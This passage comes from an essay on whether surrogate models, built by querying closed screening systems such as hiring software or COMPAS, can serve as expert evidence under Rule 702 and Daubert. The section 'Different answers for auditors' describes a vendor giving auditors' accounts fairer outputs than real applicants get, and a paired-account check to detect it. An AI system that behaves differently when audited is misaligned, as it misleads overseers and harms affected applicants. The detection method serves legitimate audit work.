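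The limit is much worse when someone uses the surrogate to search for an extreme case. If the expert runs it on 100 applications and picks the one with the highest score, the formula multiplies β by 100, so a shift of 0.01 makes the guarantee worthless. The formula was far too pessimistic in Ma and Zhao's experiments with groups of 100 candidates, where failures exceeded the permitted rate only when β reached about 0.2. But they could measure β because they had created the shift themselves. An expert usually can't, and has to retest the surrogate on queries from the new population. Such retests restored the guarantee in all 48 of Ma and Zhao's cases.

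An update to the closed system has a similar effect. If the vendor's update changed 3% of the screener's answers, a surrogate that used to disagree with the screener on 5% might now disagree on 2% to 8%. The expert can narrow this range with a few hundred new held-out queries, if the vendor still allows them.

COMPAS has a less obvious version of this problem because it converts the raw score to a number from 1 to 10 by comparing people with a local population. A surrogate trained on Broward County's final scores could therefore be wrong in another county that uses the same formula. *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center*, a study of a New Mexico jail, calls continual revalidation necessary because institutions and the people in them change. The study is about whether the score predicts misconduct, not about a surrogate's fidelity, but the same changes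 can undermine both.

### Small groups and the person suing

Suppose 40 of the 1,000 held-out applications list a foreign degree. The surrogate gets 16 of those wrong and only 34 of the other 960. Its overall disagreement rate is still 5%, but for people with foreign degrees it is 40%.

Reporting the rate for each group reveals this kind of problem only if the groups are large enough. If the surrogate had got 2 of the 40 wrong, its measured rate for foreign degrees would also be 5%, but the true rate could plausibly be from under 1% to 17%. With 40 mismatches in 800 such applications, the range would be roughly 4% to 7%. The expert should therefore decide early which groups matter to the claim, send extra queries for the small ones, and then reweight the overall figure.

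A surrogate's fidelity figure, however high, is not enough to show that it is right about a particular person. Ma and Zhao give a simple example in which a system scores half of 10,000 candidates 1 and the other half 0. A surrogate copies every score exactly except one, giving 1.1 to a candidate who scored 0. Its R² is 0.9995, but it ranks one of the worst candidates above everyone else. If that candidate sues, the surrogate's evidence about them is worthless.

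They also prove that when the real system's outputs are noisy, confirming that a surrogate ranked two close candidates correctly takes about as many queries to the real system as comparing them directly. If the version that rejected the applicant is still available, the expert should therefore query it directly. Otherwise, the surrogate's error on very similar applications is the best evidence, though weaker than a direct query.

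The mistake may also lie outside the model. Rudin and colleagues found people with long criminal records and very low COMPAS scores, including a man with 22 arrests and 40 charges whose violence score was 1, the lowest possible. They suspected that the inputs were wrong or that the calculation had missed part of the record, but they couldn't be sure. A surrogate trained on accurate records would probably give such a man a higher score, and so fail to reproduce the one he received. Similarly, the screener might have misread the dates in the applicant's résumé. An expert who types the correct dates into a clean form would miss that error, so at least one test should use the original file.

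### Different answers for auditors

A vendor that recognises the expert's accounts could give them fairer answers than it gives to real applicants. Páez notes in *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning* that researchers have shown that people can manipulate what an outsider learns about a model, including the explanations of its decisions. Testing the surrogate's fidelity would not detect this, because the held-out queries come through the same accounts as the training queries, and the surrogate would accurately reproduce the misleading answers.

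The expert needs answers that the vendor did not know were for an audit. One check is to send the same 300 applications on the same day through the expert's known account and through volunteers' ordinary accounts. Suppose repeated applications normally get the same answer, but 40 of the 300 get different answers on the two kinds of account, and in 36 of those 40 a group B applicant advances only on the expert's account. Chance can't plausibly explain that, and neither can a system update if the expert sent the two copies of each application close together. There might still be an innocent reason, such as a regional setting on the account, which the vendor should be able to document.

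In discovery, the applicant can also ask for the screener's decisions on real applicants and compare them with the surrogate's answers for the same people. If the two disagree on 5% of the expert's queries but 20% of real decisions, the screener may be treating auditors' queries differently, the sample may be unrepresentative, or the employer may have overridden the screener.

The vendor's explanations also need testing. If the vendor says the screener rejected the applicant for lacking a forklift certificate, the expert can add the certificate and resubmit the application. If the screener still rejects it, the explanation was at best incomplete. The formula in the COMPAS guide suggests that a vendor can give a wrong explanation without meaning to, but an expert who builds a surrogate around a wrong explanation will repeat the error.

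### For and against explaining closed systems

Rudin thinks people should mostly stop trying to explain closed models and replace them with models anyone can read. In their rejoinder, Rudin and colleagues describe a "chasm" between an interpretable model and an "explained" black box. An interpretable model's calculation is itself the explanation, whereas a surrogate may calculate something different from the black box.

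In *The Right to a Glass Box*, Garrett and Rudin (2024) call it a myth that readable models are less accurate, at least in criminal justice, where data are full of errors that nobody can spot inside a closed model. They want the government to justify any use of a closed model in a criminal case. Their evidence is good for predicting reoffending, where short rules based on age and past crimes do about as well as complicated models. It is less clear that readable models would do as well at screening whole résumés.

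Páez defends simple surrogates by comparing them to toy models in science, such as Boyle's law for gases or the Lotka–Volterra model of predators and prey. Scientists learn from these models even though they leave out nearly everything. Páez accepts that a surrogate's structure doesn't resemble the closed model's, but argues that the surrogate only needs to help a particular person use the closed model and draw conclusions about it. On this view, a short decision tree could give a rejected applicant a useful idea of what helps people pass the screener, even if the tree's results often differ from the screener's.

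The two positions serve different needs, so they conflict less than they seem to. An employer choosing a screener can take Rudin's advice and buy one that people can read, but an applicant already rejected by a closed screener can't. Páez's standard is also too weak for the applicant, because a model can help people understand a system in general and still be wrong about the fact in dispute. Rudin and colleagues' own age curve is a partial surrogate for COMPAS, and it was useful mainly because they stated their assumptions and used it to test a specific claim.

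An expert could reasonably show jurors a short decision tree to help them follow the evidence, and rely on the screener's outputs for paired applications as proof. Páez warns, however, that small changes in the training data can alter a whole tree. Before showing a tree to jurors, the expert should retrain it on several random halves of the log. If ZIP code is at the top of one tree and years of experience is at the top of the next, the vendor's lawyer will be able to produce a third tree with a different factor at the top.

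## How courts have judged stand-ins and closed software

Judges have often had to decide whether one thing can stand in for another as evidence. Employees have used statistical models in place of pay decisions they never saw, and a man with lung cancer relied on experiments with mice. Other cases, mostly criminal, have turned on whether to trust a program whose owner won't let anyone read the code. These cases are only analogies for a queried surrogate, but they cover most of the objections the vendor's lawyers are likely to raise.

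### Models of an employer's decisions

In *Bazemore v. Friday* (1986), the U.S. Supreme Court considered statistical models that served much the same purpose as a surrogate. Black employees of North Carolina's Agricultural Extension Service alleged that it paid them less than white colleagues in the same positions. The United States had joined the case on their side. Its expert used regression, which estimates how much each of several factors contributes to an outcome, to predict salary from race, education, length of service and job title. The average black employee earned an estimated $331 a year less than a comparable white employee in 1974 and $395 less in 1975.

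The lower courts rejected the regressions for leaving out other influences on pay, particularly raises that varied by county. The appeals court said a model should include every measurable factor that might affect salary. All nine justices disagreed. Justice Brennan wrote that leaving out variables will normally "affect the analysis' probativeness, not its admissibility," meaning that the model carries less weight but can still be used as evidence.

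The plaintiffs had good support for their choice of factors. An official had testified that education, tenure, job title and job performance determined salaries, and the model by the plaintiffs' expert included the first three. The Extension Service's own expert used a similar model and found a salary gap of $384 for 1975. The gap grew to $475 when the model also included employees' "quartile rank", which the appeals court thought was the only discretionary part of the salary calculation. The United States also presented evidence that black employees were not concentrated in the counties that contributed least to salaries, so differences between counties could hardly explain the gap.

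The applicant's expert could do the same. If one of the vendor's engineers testifies that the screener considers experience, qualifications, ZIP code and the time taken to fill in the form, the surrogate should include as many of these as possible. If the expert has no data on time, they could show that applicants from groups A and B take about the same time, which would make time an unlikely explanation for the gap.

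Brennan added in a *Bazemore* footnote that some regressions might be too incomplete to admit, although most courts largely ignored this, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Supreme Court Again Strikes Down a Regression Model*. Schachtman Law's *Confounding in the Lower Courts* points out that *Bazemore* predates *Daubert* and the revised Rule 702. A judge must now find it more likely than not that the expert had sufficient data and a reliable method, so *Bazemore*'s statement that missing variables "normally" affect a regression's weight rather than its admissibility probably has less force than it did in 1986.

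A judge can admit a model as evidence and still find it flawed. Students for Fair Admissions, a group that opposes the use of race in admissions, offered a regression of admissions decisions in its suit against the U.S. Naval Academy. The judge found that it failed to account for many other factors the Academy considered, according to *Litigating the Impact of Race* (Gurrea, Dutra and Schwartz, 2025). Gurrea was the expert who had criticised the model in the case, so this account comes from the winning side. But the criticism is standard, and would apply equally to a surrogate of the flight search site that lacked punctuality data.

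Errors in the data are more dangerous than missing factors. In *Equal Employment Opportunity Commission v. Freeman* (2015), the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law (the EEOC) alleged that an events company's criminal and credit checks screened out black applicants disproportionately, and that the criminal checks did the same to men. The agency's expert, the psychologist Kevin Murphy, compiled a database that was supposed to represent the company's checks. The Fourth Circuit upheld its exclusion for several reasons:

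- Murphy left out hundreds of applicants for whom the company had supplied complete records, and half of its branch offices.
- He included only 19 applicants from after mid-October 2008, and recorded all but one of them as failing. In the rest of the data, 3.5% failed the criminal check and 9.9% the credit check.
- The trial judge looked at 41 people for whom the EEOC wanted back pay, and found at least one error or omission for 29 of them. Seven were missing altogether, and Murphy had counted nine twice.
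- Murphy's later reports left some of these errors in place and added new ones.

Without Murphy's testimony, the EEOC lost before trial. The appeals judges expressed no opinion on whether the checks discriminated. In a separate opinion, Judge Agee accused Murphy of cherry-picking and noted signs that he had used whatever data was easiest to get.

A surrogate trained on bad labels would reproduce the errors, and its held-out queries would probably contain the same errors, so a good fidelity figure wouldn't reveal them. The expert should compare a random sample of log entries with the saved originals. If 200 entries contain no mistakes, the log's error rate is probably below 1.5%. Random mistakes might help the vendor by making a gap look smaller. If the two groups were the same size and the expert swapped the group labels on a random 5% of applications, a true gap of 6 points would appear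 as 5.4 points on average. But errors that aren't random, such as including mostly failures, can create a gap that doesn't exist.

### Mice, workers and test cars

Robert Joiner was an electrician who had worked for years with transformer fluid, some of it contaminated with chemicals called PCBs. He developed lung cancer and sued the manufacturers. His experts relied partly on studies of mice, and the trial judge excluded their opinions. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld that decision in *General Electric Co. v. Joiner* (1997).

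The mice differed from Joiner in important ways. Researchers had injected massive, concentrated doses of PCBs into the abdomens or stomachs of infant mice, whereas Joiner was an adult who got fluid with a much lower concentration of PCBs on his skin and sometimes in his eyes and mouth. The mice also developed a different type of cancer, and one expert admitted that no study had found that PCBs cause cancer in any other species.

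Joiner's side argued as if the only question was whether animal studies can ever support an expert's opinion, and didn't explain why these results should apply to him anyway. The justices answered that the question was whether these particular studies supported these experts' opinions. A judge may exclude an opinion if the "analytical gap" between it and the data is too wide, and need not accept an expert's word that the two are connected. In a partial dissent reproduced by FindLaw, Justice Stevens objected that the Court was judging the science when the record contained only one of the studies the experts had used, which came from at least thirteen researchers.

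Lower courts have applied this reasoning to other stand-ins. In *In Re Rezulin Products Liability Litigation*, a federal judge considered the type of cell and the dose, and found that research on cell death in cell cultures did not fit the experts' opinion about a drug's effects on patients. Faegre Drinker's *Eleventh Circuit Affirms Exclusion of Expert Opinion Based on Unjustified Analogy* (2022) reports that an appeals court upheld another exclusion of this kind.

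A surrogate has a big advantage over mice because the expert can send the same application to the surrogate and the screener and see whether they agree. Nobody could ethically have given people large doses of PCBs to check whether the mice were a good guide. So for applications like the held-out queries, the expert has measured the gap that worried the justices. The gap remains a problem wherever the expert can't measure it. If the expert used a surrogate of June's version to explain the rejection in March, with no evidence linking the two versions, *Joiner* would be a strong reason to exclude the opinion.

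In *Tyson Foods, Inc. v. Bouaphakeo*, a sample of workers stood in for a whole workforce. Employees at a pork plant in Iowa wanted overtime pay for the time they spent putting on and taking off protective gear. Tyson had never recorded those times. The employees' expert analysed 744 videotaped observations and calculated an average of 18 minutes a day in two departments and 21.25 minutes in the third. A second expert added the average to each employee's recorded hours and subtracted any time that Tyson had already paid for changing. For someone in the third department with 39.125 recorded hours over six days and one paid hour of changing time, the calculation was

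39.125 + (6 × 21.25 / 60) − 1 = 40.25 hours

That is a quarter of an hour over the 40-hour limit. By the same calculation, 212 employees had worked no overtime and could recover nothing.

Tyson objected that employees wore different gear and took different amounts of time, so an average could not prove anyone's individual claim. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the employees in March 2016 by six votes to two, according to SCOTUSblog's *Tyson Foods, Inc. v. Bouaphakeo*. Justice Kennedy reasoned that each employee could have relied on the same study in an individual suit, because they all worked in one plant, did similar work and were under the same pay policy. He distinguished *Wal-Mart v. Dukes*, in which 1.5 million employees tried to sue together although local managers had discretion over decisions about them.

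A single screener is more like the pork plant than Wal-Mart, since it runs the same computation on every application. But vendors may adjust their software for each customer. According to Cen and colleagues, Workday does this, so the logic applied to Derek Mobley, the lead plaintiff in the suit against it, varied among the more than one hundred employers that rejected him. A surrogate of one employer's version would be weak evidence of how another's works.

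*Tyson* is weaker support for a surrogate than it first appears. The company had broken a legal duty to keep records, and Kennedy relied on an older case that lets employees fill such a gap with reasonable estimates. The applicant would have to show that the vendor or employer had a comparable duty. The company also never asked for a *Daubert* hearing on the studies, so the jury alone decided how persuasive they were. The jury awarded about $2.9 million, less than half what the second expert's figures supported, after deciding that changing during meal breaks was not paid work.

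Courts have a more specific rule for physical tests. If a party offers a test to show how an accident happened, the test conditions must be substantially similar to those of the accident but need not be identical. In *Robbins v. Whelan* (1981), the First Circuit held that a trial judge should have admitted a federal report on the stopping distances of new cars. The plaintiffs wanted to use it, along with skid marks, to show that the defendant had been speeding. The tests did not reproduce the accident exactly, but they were similar enough to help the jury.

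The same court took a stricter view in *Fusco v. General Motors* (1993). Carol Fusco claimed that part of her Chevrolet Chevette's steering had broken and caused a crash. General Motors wanted to show jurors a film of a test driver in a Chevette whose steering had been rigged to fail. The company said the film only illustrated general principles, for which judges require less similarity to the accident. The First Circuit upheld the exclusion of the film because it looked so much like a re-enactment that jurors might have taken it as one.

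This distinction matters when an expert demonstrates a surrogate in court. An expert who uses it to show what the screener does should establish that the version, settings and kinds of application are substantially similar. The expert could more easily use a simplified model just to explain how a ZIP code can act as a proxy for ethnicity. But a short decision tree shown in court could mislead jurors much as the Chevette film could, because they might mistake it for the screener's real rule.

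### Programs that nobody outside could read

The most developed disputes about closed software concern TrueAllele, a program that analyses mixtures of several people's DNA. It calculates a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if a suspect contributed DNA divided by its probability if an unrelated person did instead. TrueAllele's developer, Mark Perlin, and his company, Cybergenetics, treat the source code as a trade secret.

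California prosecutors used TrueAllele against Martell Chubbs, whom they charged with the 1977 murder of a 17-year-old. His lawyer said DNA was the only evidence against him. An earlier laboratory had estimated that about one in 10,000 African Americans would have the matching profile. TrueAllele calculated that a match with Chubbs was 1.62 quintillion times likelier than a chance match with an unrelated Black person. The defence wanted the source code to find out what assumptions had produced such a different number.

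The trial judge ordered the prosecution to disclose the code, and excluded the TrueAllele results when it refused. The California Court of Appeal reversed him in *The People v. The Superior Court of Los Angeles County* (2015). The judges held that, even if a protective order would keep the code secret, Chubbs had to show specifically why it was relevant and necessary to his defence. His expert had declared that reading the code was the only satisfactory way to check the analysis, but didn't explain what he would do with it. The defence already had patents, articles and operating manuals. The judges also agreed with a Pennsylvania court that "scientists can validate the reliability of a computerized process" even if the public can't see its source code.

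Cybergenetics had offered to run TrueAllele on a limited set of data from the defence and to demonstrate it to the defence's experts. It would not give them a working copy, which it sold for $60,000. The offer would have let them test the program from outside, but only as far as the company allowed.

The *Chubbs* decision has limited authority despite the attention it receives. It is unpublished, so California's court rules generally forbid lawyers and judges from citing it. It also decided whether Chubbs could overcome a trade secret privilege before trial, not whether a jury could hear the results. According to Justia's summary of *California v. Superior Court (Dominguez)*, another California panel reversed an order to hand over the rival program STRmix, its source code and its developer's internal validation studies. The defendant in that case had asked for the program as well as its code.

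Cybergenetics defends the outcome in *Chubbs* by pointing out that nine programs all found Chubbs's DNA in the sample. A table in another Cybergenetics presentation gives their likelihood ratios on a logarithmic scale, from 4.00 to 18.21. The highest, TrueAllele's, is more than 100 trillion times the lowest. Simpler methods use less of the information in a sample, so the low figures aren't necessarily wrong. But the comparison is much better evidence that Chubbs's DNA was there than that any particular number is right. The same could be true of surrogates. If three surrogates put the gap between groups at 2, 6 and 15 points, all three would show the screener favouring the same group, but a court would still need a reason to choose one of the figures.

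In *State v. Pickett* (2021), New Jersey's intermediate appeals court reached the opposite conclusion. It allowed an independent expert to examine TrueAllele's source code before a hearing on whether the results were admissible, according to *Victory for Transparency in Probabilistic Genotyping Case* (2021) by Harvard's Cyberlaw Clinic, which had filed a brief in favour of access.

Cen and colleagues describe several reasons for the decision. Perlin had written six of the seven peer-reviewed validation studies that the state relied on, and the seventh acknowledged his involvement. The version of the program used on Corey Pickett's sample was newer than all seven studies. The defence could also point to an error that outside testing had missed in a similar program, FST. After a court ordered the disclosure of FST's code, reviewers found that the program dropped certain uninformative parts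 of the DNA from its calculation, which could overstate the likelihood of guilt. Pickett's lawyers could therefore describe a kind of mistake that an expert might find in the code they wanted, whereas Chubbs's expert had asked for code in general terms.

The New Jersey judges also rejected the company's terms for access. The expert would have had to read the code at the prosecutor's office under video surveillance, without electronic devices, and take notes by hand. A breach would have triggered an automatic $1 million penalty. The judges thought these terms made meaningful review impossible.

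*Pickett* is in the minority. Cen and colleagues found 24 TrueAllele proceedings with disputes over source code, and in 21 of them the court did not compel disclosure. In the other three, the defence argued that reviews of comparable software had uncovered errors that could not have been found any other way. The researchers conclude that the legal standard made little difference, since courts mostly refused disclosure under both *Frye* and *Daubert*. But only four of the proceedings were under *Daubert*. In three, state courts refused disclosure, and in the fourth, a federal court ordered it. Four proceedings are too few to predict how a federal judge would rule on the applicant's request. Still, one of the refusals came from Nebraska's highest court, which held in *State v. Simmer* that *Daubert* did not require independent testing of the code, although testing is one of the *Daubert* factors.

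The Sixth Circuit relied on outside testing in *United States v. Gissantaner* (2021). A program called STRmix had calculated that the DNA on a gun was 49 million times more likely if Daniel Gissantaner had contributed to it than if he had not. The trial judge excluded the result, but the appeals judges reversed. Scientists had tested STRmix on laboratory mixtures of known people's DNA. In one study it wrongly linked people to mixtures only about 1% of the time, mostly with low likelihood ratios. STRmix's developers had written many of the published studies, but the judges thought peer review provided enough independence. They did not make public access to the code a condition of reliability.

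New Jersey's Supreme Court had gone further in *State v. Chun* (2008), about the Alcotest, a machine that measures alcohol on a driver's breath. During the case, software specialists examined the machine's source code and found an error that could produce a wrong result in some tests that needed a third breath sample. Ordinary accuracy tests could easily have missed the error, because most drivers give only two samples. The court held that the Alcotest was generally reliable, but ordered the state to correct the program and dealt separately with results the error might have affected.

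Wisconsin's Supreme Court accepted much less in *State v. Loomis* (2016). Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to charges arising from a drive-by shooting, and the judge sentenced him to six years in prison after considering his high COMPAS scores, among other things. Loomis argued that he could not challenge the scores without knowing how COMPAS calculated them. Cen and colleagues report that the court thought it was enough that he could check the scores, his criminal history inputs, and the developer's practitioner guide. (The developer later called that guide's formula informal in its dispute with Rudin and colleagues.) The court also accepted a New York validation study, although nobody had completed one for Wisconsin.

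The court did require future reports to carry a written warning about COMPAS's secrecy and the lack of a Wisconsin validation study. *Loomis* is about due process at sentencing, so it does not establish that COMPAS would pass Rule 702. But it suggests that a judge can easily accept a validation study done elsewhere. If the vendor offers a bias study of office jobs in another state, the applicant's expert should test how the screener treats applications for this employer's warehouse jobs.

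### When judges looked inside

Judges have most readily accepted outside testing when scientists could run a program on samples with known answers and publish the results. They have been more willing to order access to the code when the defence could name an error that such tests would miss, or when the developer had done nearly all the testing. A general complaint about secrecy has rarely been enough. The ABA Journal's *Trade secret privilege is bad for criminal justice* objects that companies do almost all validation of DNA software in-house, and that different programs can give different results for the same sample. Both points are true, but *Chubbs* suggests that a court will also ask what reading the code would add.

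Whether an objection goes to admissibility or weight depends a good deal on how specific it is and how much of the opinion it affects. An early edition of the manual for judges that the National Academies now help produce observed that fights over statistical evidence more often concern weight or sufficiency than admissibility. The cases on stand-ins are broadly consistent with this, although the expert can't count on it:

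| Objection | How courts treated it | The same objection to the surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| The model omits some factors | Usually as a matter of weight, in *Bazemore* | It has no data on how long applicants took over the form |
| The data are full of errors | As a reason to exclude, in *Freeman* | The log mislabels groups and counts some applications twice |
| The stand-in differs from the real thing in ways the expert hasn't explained | As a reason to exclude, in *Joiner* | The expert studied June's version but gives an opinion about March's |
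| An average doesn't describe each person | As a matter of weight, in *Tyson*, where the employer had kept no records and sought no *Daubert* hearing | A gap between groups doesn't show why the screener rejected this applicant |
| The test conditions were different | As a matter of weight in *Robbins* and a reason to exclude in *Fusco* | The expert used the public form, but the employer has its own settings |

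The vendor's lawyers will try to present every flaw as an example of the second or third objection, while the applicant's lawyer will try to present it as an omitted factor. A surrogate might leave out an applicant's school, for example. If schools explain a small share of the screener's decisions and the surrogate still has high fidelity in both groups, the omission resembles the one in *Bazemore*. If the expert concludes that the screener uses ethnicity, but schools could explain the whole difference in outcomes between the groups, the omission leaves a gap between the data and the conclusion like the one in *Joiner*.

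### Should challengers get the same treatment as vendors?

Cybergenetics argues that scientists can establish a program's reliability by testing it, without reading the source code. By the same reasoning, a challenger can argue that if a vendor's tests of outputs are good enough to show how a closed program behaves, a judge shouldn't reject someone else's tests merely because that person hasn't seen inside the program. The applicant could reasonably say this if the vendor defended the screener with a bias study based only on its outputs.

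The argument seems right as an answer to that one objection. Rule 702 sets the same conditions for both sides' experts, and nothing in its text makes evidence more reliable because the company that owns the system produced it. But two studies that rely on outputs can still differ greatly in quality, and the vendor has some advantages.

A DNA laboratory controls its test inputs. It can mix samples from known people in known proportions, including difficult mixtures, and repeat the test as often as it likes. The screener's vendor can likewise run millions of applications with an employer's exact settings, while the applicant's expert may have only a few thousand queries through a public form. However, the same control makes it easy to design a study with reassuring results. If all of the vendor's test applications listed ten years' experience, the screener might advance nearly everyone in both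 groups. The measured gap would then be close to zero, even if the screener treated less experienced applicants in the two groups very differently.

The vendor can also keep the March version of the screener and run every test on it, while the expert has to look for signs of an update. This advantage counts only if the vendor tests the version in dispute. In *Pickett*, the developer could have validated the version used on the defendant's sample before the state relied on it, but all of the studies covered earlier versions.

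A judge could reduce both advantages by having the vendor run the expert's applications on the March version while a neutral specialist watches. This test should cover enough applications, chosen by the expert, to measure the gap, unlike the limited testing that Cybergenetics offered Chubbs. A vendor that refused would find it harder to complain that the expert had tested the wrong version.

Some differences favour the challenger. DNA software has to identify correctly who contributed to a sample, so its developer needs test samples whose contributors are already known. The applicant has to prove what answers the screener gives, so the expert doesn't need to know who would have been good at the job.

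The two sides may also be trying to prove different things. Showing that a program has a fault takes only one repeatable example, while showing that it has no serious fault means considering every situation in which one might occur. Suppose an error affects one application in 1,000. A vendor that tested 2,000 random applications would have about a 14% chance of missing it, and would otherwise probably see it only a few times. A judge could therefore reasonably ask for more testing before accepting that the screener never penalises a foreign degree than before accepting that it sometimes does. The side alleging a fault loses this advantage when both sides are estimating a rate, such as the gap between groups A and B.

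The equal-treatment argument is strongest for recorded outputs, because vendors' validation studies use them. The applicant's nearest equivalent is the count from the 2,000 held-out answers, which gave a gap of 6 ± 4.2 points. The surrogate adds a second model and more assumptions, which the expert has to defend separately. If the correction from the held-out queries narrowed the interval to ± 2.0 points, the vendor could fairly ask for proof that those queries came from the same population and version as the rest of the evidence, even if its own study was no more transparent.

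Holding both studies to the same standard doesn't guarantee that either will be admitted. A judge who noticed that both had used unrepresentative applications could exclude both. Appeals courts also give trial judges considerable discretion, so two judges might treat similar studies differently without either being reversed. No court seems to have adopted the equal-treatment argument for a surrogate built by querying a closed system. The applicant's lawyer would do best to use the vendor's study to answer the objection that the expert never saw the code, and to rely on the expert's own log and error measurements for everything else.

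## Applying Rule 702 and the Daubert factors to a surrogate

Suppose the vendor asks the judge to exclude the applicant's expert. No reported decision seems to cover a surrogate of this kind, so the rulings below are analysis rather than precedent, and another judge could reasonably disagree.

Much depends on the record, so this section uses a hypothetical one. Groups A and B are ethnic groups who mostly live in different ZIP codes. In April and May, the expert sent the screener 10,000 applications drawn at random from a pool modelled on the employer's real applicants, half from each group. The vendor was still running the version that had rejected the applicant in March. The expert trained the surrogate on 8,000 of the results and held out 1,000 from each group. The surrogate's output differs from the screener's on 5% of the held-out applications in each group. The mismatches cancel out,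 so the corrected gap is 6 ± 2 percentage points in favour of group A. In June, before the expert had sent any pairs of applications that differed in only one detail or resubmitted the applicant's own, the vendor replaced the screener and deleted the old version.

The expert wants to give three opinions:

- **Rates:** the screener advanced group A more often than group B.
- **Factor:** the screener used ethnicity to decide.
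- **Cause:** the applicant's ethnicity caused their rejection.

### What the judges' manual asks

A judge might start with the AI chapter of the *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence*. Baker and Hobart (2025), in *Reference Guide on Artificial Intelligence*, open with four sets of questions that judges should be able to answer:

1. How are people using the AI model, or proposing to use it in court, and did its designers build it for that purpose?
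2. Does the jury or other fact finder understand its strengths, limitations and risks, such as bias?
3. Is it authentic, relevant, reliable and material, and would using or admitting it be consistent with the Constitution, statutes and rules of evidence?
4. Has an algorithm, a human or a combination of them made any "judicial decision", and is there a record that a higher court could review?

The fourth set is mainly about courts that use AI, for example in sentencing, so it hardly matters here. The question about purpose is more useful. The expert built the surrogate to predict the screener's answers, and the opinion on rates uses it that way. The opinion on the factor uses it to explain those answers, which it may do badly even if it predicts them well.

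The question about understanding matters because jurors could easily take "95% fidelity" to mean that the expert is 95% sure of discrimination. The third set mostly restates the legal tests, so the judge still has to apply Rule 702 to answer it.

Baker and Hobart also advise courts to examine each AI system on its own facts instead of relying on precedent alone. Even if an appeals court approved one surrogate, another expert's surrogate of a different system would need its own check. They think judges can do this without being programmers if they know what to ask, which partly answers Chief Justice Rehnquist's worry that judges would have to become amateur scientists.

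### Data, method and conclusion

Under Rule 702(b), the applicant must show that the expert had enough data for the particular opinion. The 2,000 held-out answers are more than enough to estimate a gap between two groups, but the expert can hardly use the same log to separate the effect of ethnicity from the effect of ZIP code.

The vendor's best objection to the data is probably that the log leaves out some kinds of real applicant. Perhaps 10% of them came through a recruitment agency and filled in a different form. The judge can ask how differently the screener would have to treat those people to change the conclusion. If both groups use agencies equally often, the overall gap is

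0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × (gap among agency applicants)

The overall gap falls to zero only if the screener favours group B by 54 points among agency applicants. Without evidence of a gap that large, omitting those applicants should affect the weight of the evidence, not its admissibility. If half of all applicants had come through agencies, a 6-point gap in group B's favour among them would cancel the result, and the judge could well find the data insufficient.

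Rule 702(c) requires a reliable method, and the vendor will argue that two surrogates can match the screener equally well while following different rules. That is a serious problem for the expert's opinion on the factor, which comes from reading the surrogate's rules. It does not affect the opinion on rates, because the correction subtracts the surrogate's average error whatever rules the surrogate follows. A surrogate with unusual rules usually widens the interval but doesn't bias the estimate. The applicant still has to show that the held-out queries were a random sample and played no part in the training. The judge should find out which step of the argument relies on the surrogate and whether the held-out queries check that step.

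The vendor can object under Rule 702(d) that the expert misused a sound method, for example by reporting only the luckiest of 30 surrogates. The applicant can respond by handing over the log, the code and the discarded surrogates so that the vendor's expert can rerun the analysis. An expert who can't reproduce their own figures should not testify to them. Getting the same figures again largely answers the objection, provided the dated files show that the held-out queries were not used in training.

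Condition (d) also limits what the expert may say. The expert could say that in April and May the screener advanced applications like these about 6 percentage points more often for group A, give or take 2 points. "The screener is biased" is too vague, because jurors could take it to mean that the rates differ, that the screener uses ethnicity, or that somebody at the vendor intended it to do so.

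### Testing and peer review

The *Daubert* factors help the judge decide whether the applicant has met these conditions. The surrogate does well on the testing factor because the expert compared it with the screener on 2,000 applications that were not in the surrogate's training data. The vendor can object that nobody can repeat the queries now that the March version is gone. The applicant can reply that anyone can repeat the calculations from the log, and that the vendor may have its own record of the same answers.

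The burden is on the applicant, so the vendor doesn't have to disprove anything. But if the vendor's server records match the expert's log, the vendor will struggle to argue that the test can't be verified. If neither side can confirm the recorded answers, the judge has to decide whether the expert's logging was reliable enough on its own.

Nobody has tested the claim that ethnicity made the difference, though. That would have taken paired applications, and the expert didn't send any.

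On peer review, the applicant can cite published work on surrogates and on prediction-powered inference, the correction the expert used. The vendor will say that other people did this work on other systems, and that some of the results are discouraging. Tan and colleagues, for example, failed to imitate COMPAS closely. The vendor can add that the expert built this surrogate for a lawsuit, and the Ninth Circuit wanted other objective support for research done for litigation.

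A judge can't reasonably expect a journal to publish an analysis of one employer's screener before trial, and *Daubert* does not require publication. The judge should look at how closely the expert followed the published method. An expert who applied the standard correction to a random sample can rely on the proofs behind it, but an expert who invented a new way to rank the screener's "most important" factors can't rely on articles about other methods.

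### Which error rate?

*Daubert* refers to a technique's known or potential rate of error, but surrogate modelling in general has no useful single rate. Tan and colleagues' surrogates copied a simple police formula well and COMPAS badly. A judge could learn almost nothing about the screener from an average of those results. Neither the vendor seeking to exclude this surrogate nor the applicant offering it should be able to rely on how well other surrogates performed.

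The error rate of this surrogate on this screener is much more relevant. The expert has measured it at 5% in each group, but that is not the probability that the expert's opinion is wrong. For the opinion on rates, the relevant error is the margin of 2 points. If the screener treated the groups equally, a corrected gap of at least 6 points would occur by chance far less than once in a million such studies. For the opinion on cause, the same surrogate could easily be wrong most of the time.

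The vendor might still say that the expert's whole procedure is unproven, even if the figures look good. The expert could respond with a blind trial, in which a colleague builds 20 artificial screeners with known gaps and the expert estimates each gap without knowing the true value. If all 20 of the expert's intervals contain the true gap, the procedure's failure rate is probably below about 14%. Liu and Yang tested their auditor in a similar way, using planted flaws. Artificial screeners may be easier to imitate than a commercial one, but a judge would learn more from this trial than from a list of successful surrogates that other people built.

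### Standards and general acceptance

No professional body appears to have published standards for surrogates offered as evidence, so the applicant can show only that the expert wrote down a plan and followed it. The vendor will reply that an expert who writes the rules can make them easy to satisfy. Dennis Carlson had this problem, among others, in *Kumho Tire*, where no other expert seemed to use his two-out-of-four test.

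The expert's best defence is that most of the plan is ordinary statistics. Random sampling, held-out testing and confidence intervals all have accepted rules that don't depend on surrogates. The judge can also check whether the plan allowed for failure. If the expert committed in writing, before the first query, to report no clear gap whenever the interval included zero, the plan limited what they could claim. A plan written in July, after the expert had seen the results, deserves much less credit.

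General acceptance is harder to show. Machine-learning researchers routinely train one model to imitate another, often to get a smaller and cheaper copy. But the applicant needs experts to accept surrogates as a way of drawing conclusions about a closed system, and experts disagree about that use. Le Merrer and colleagues expect courts to give such evidence little weight, and Rudin objects to explaining closed models with surrogates at all.

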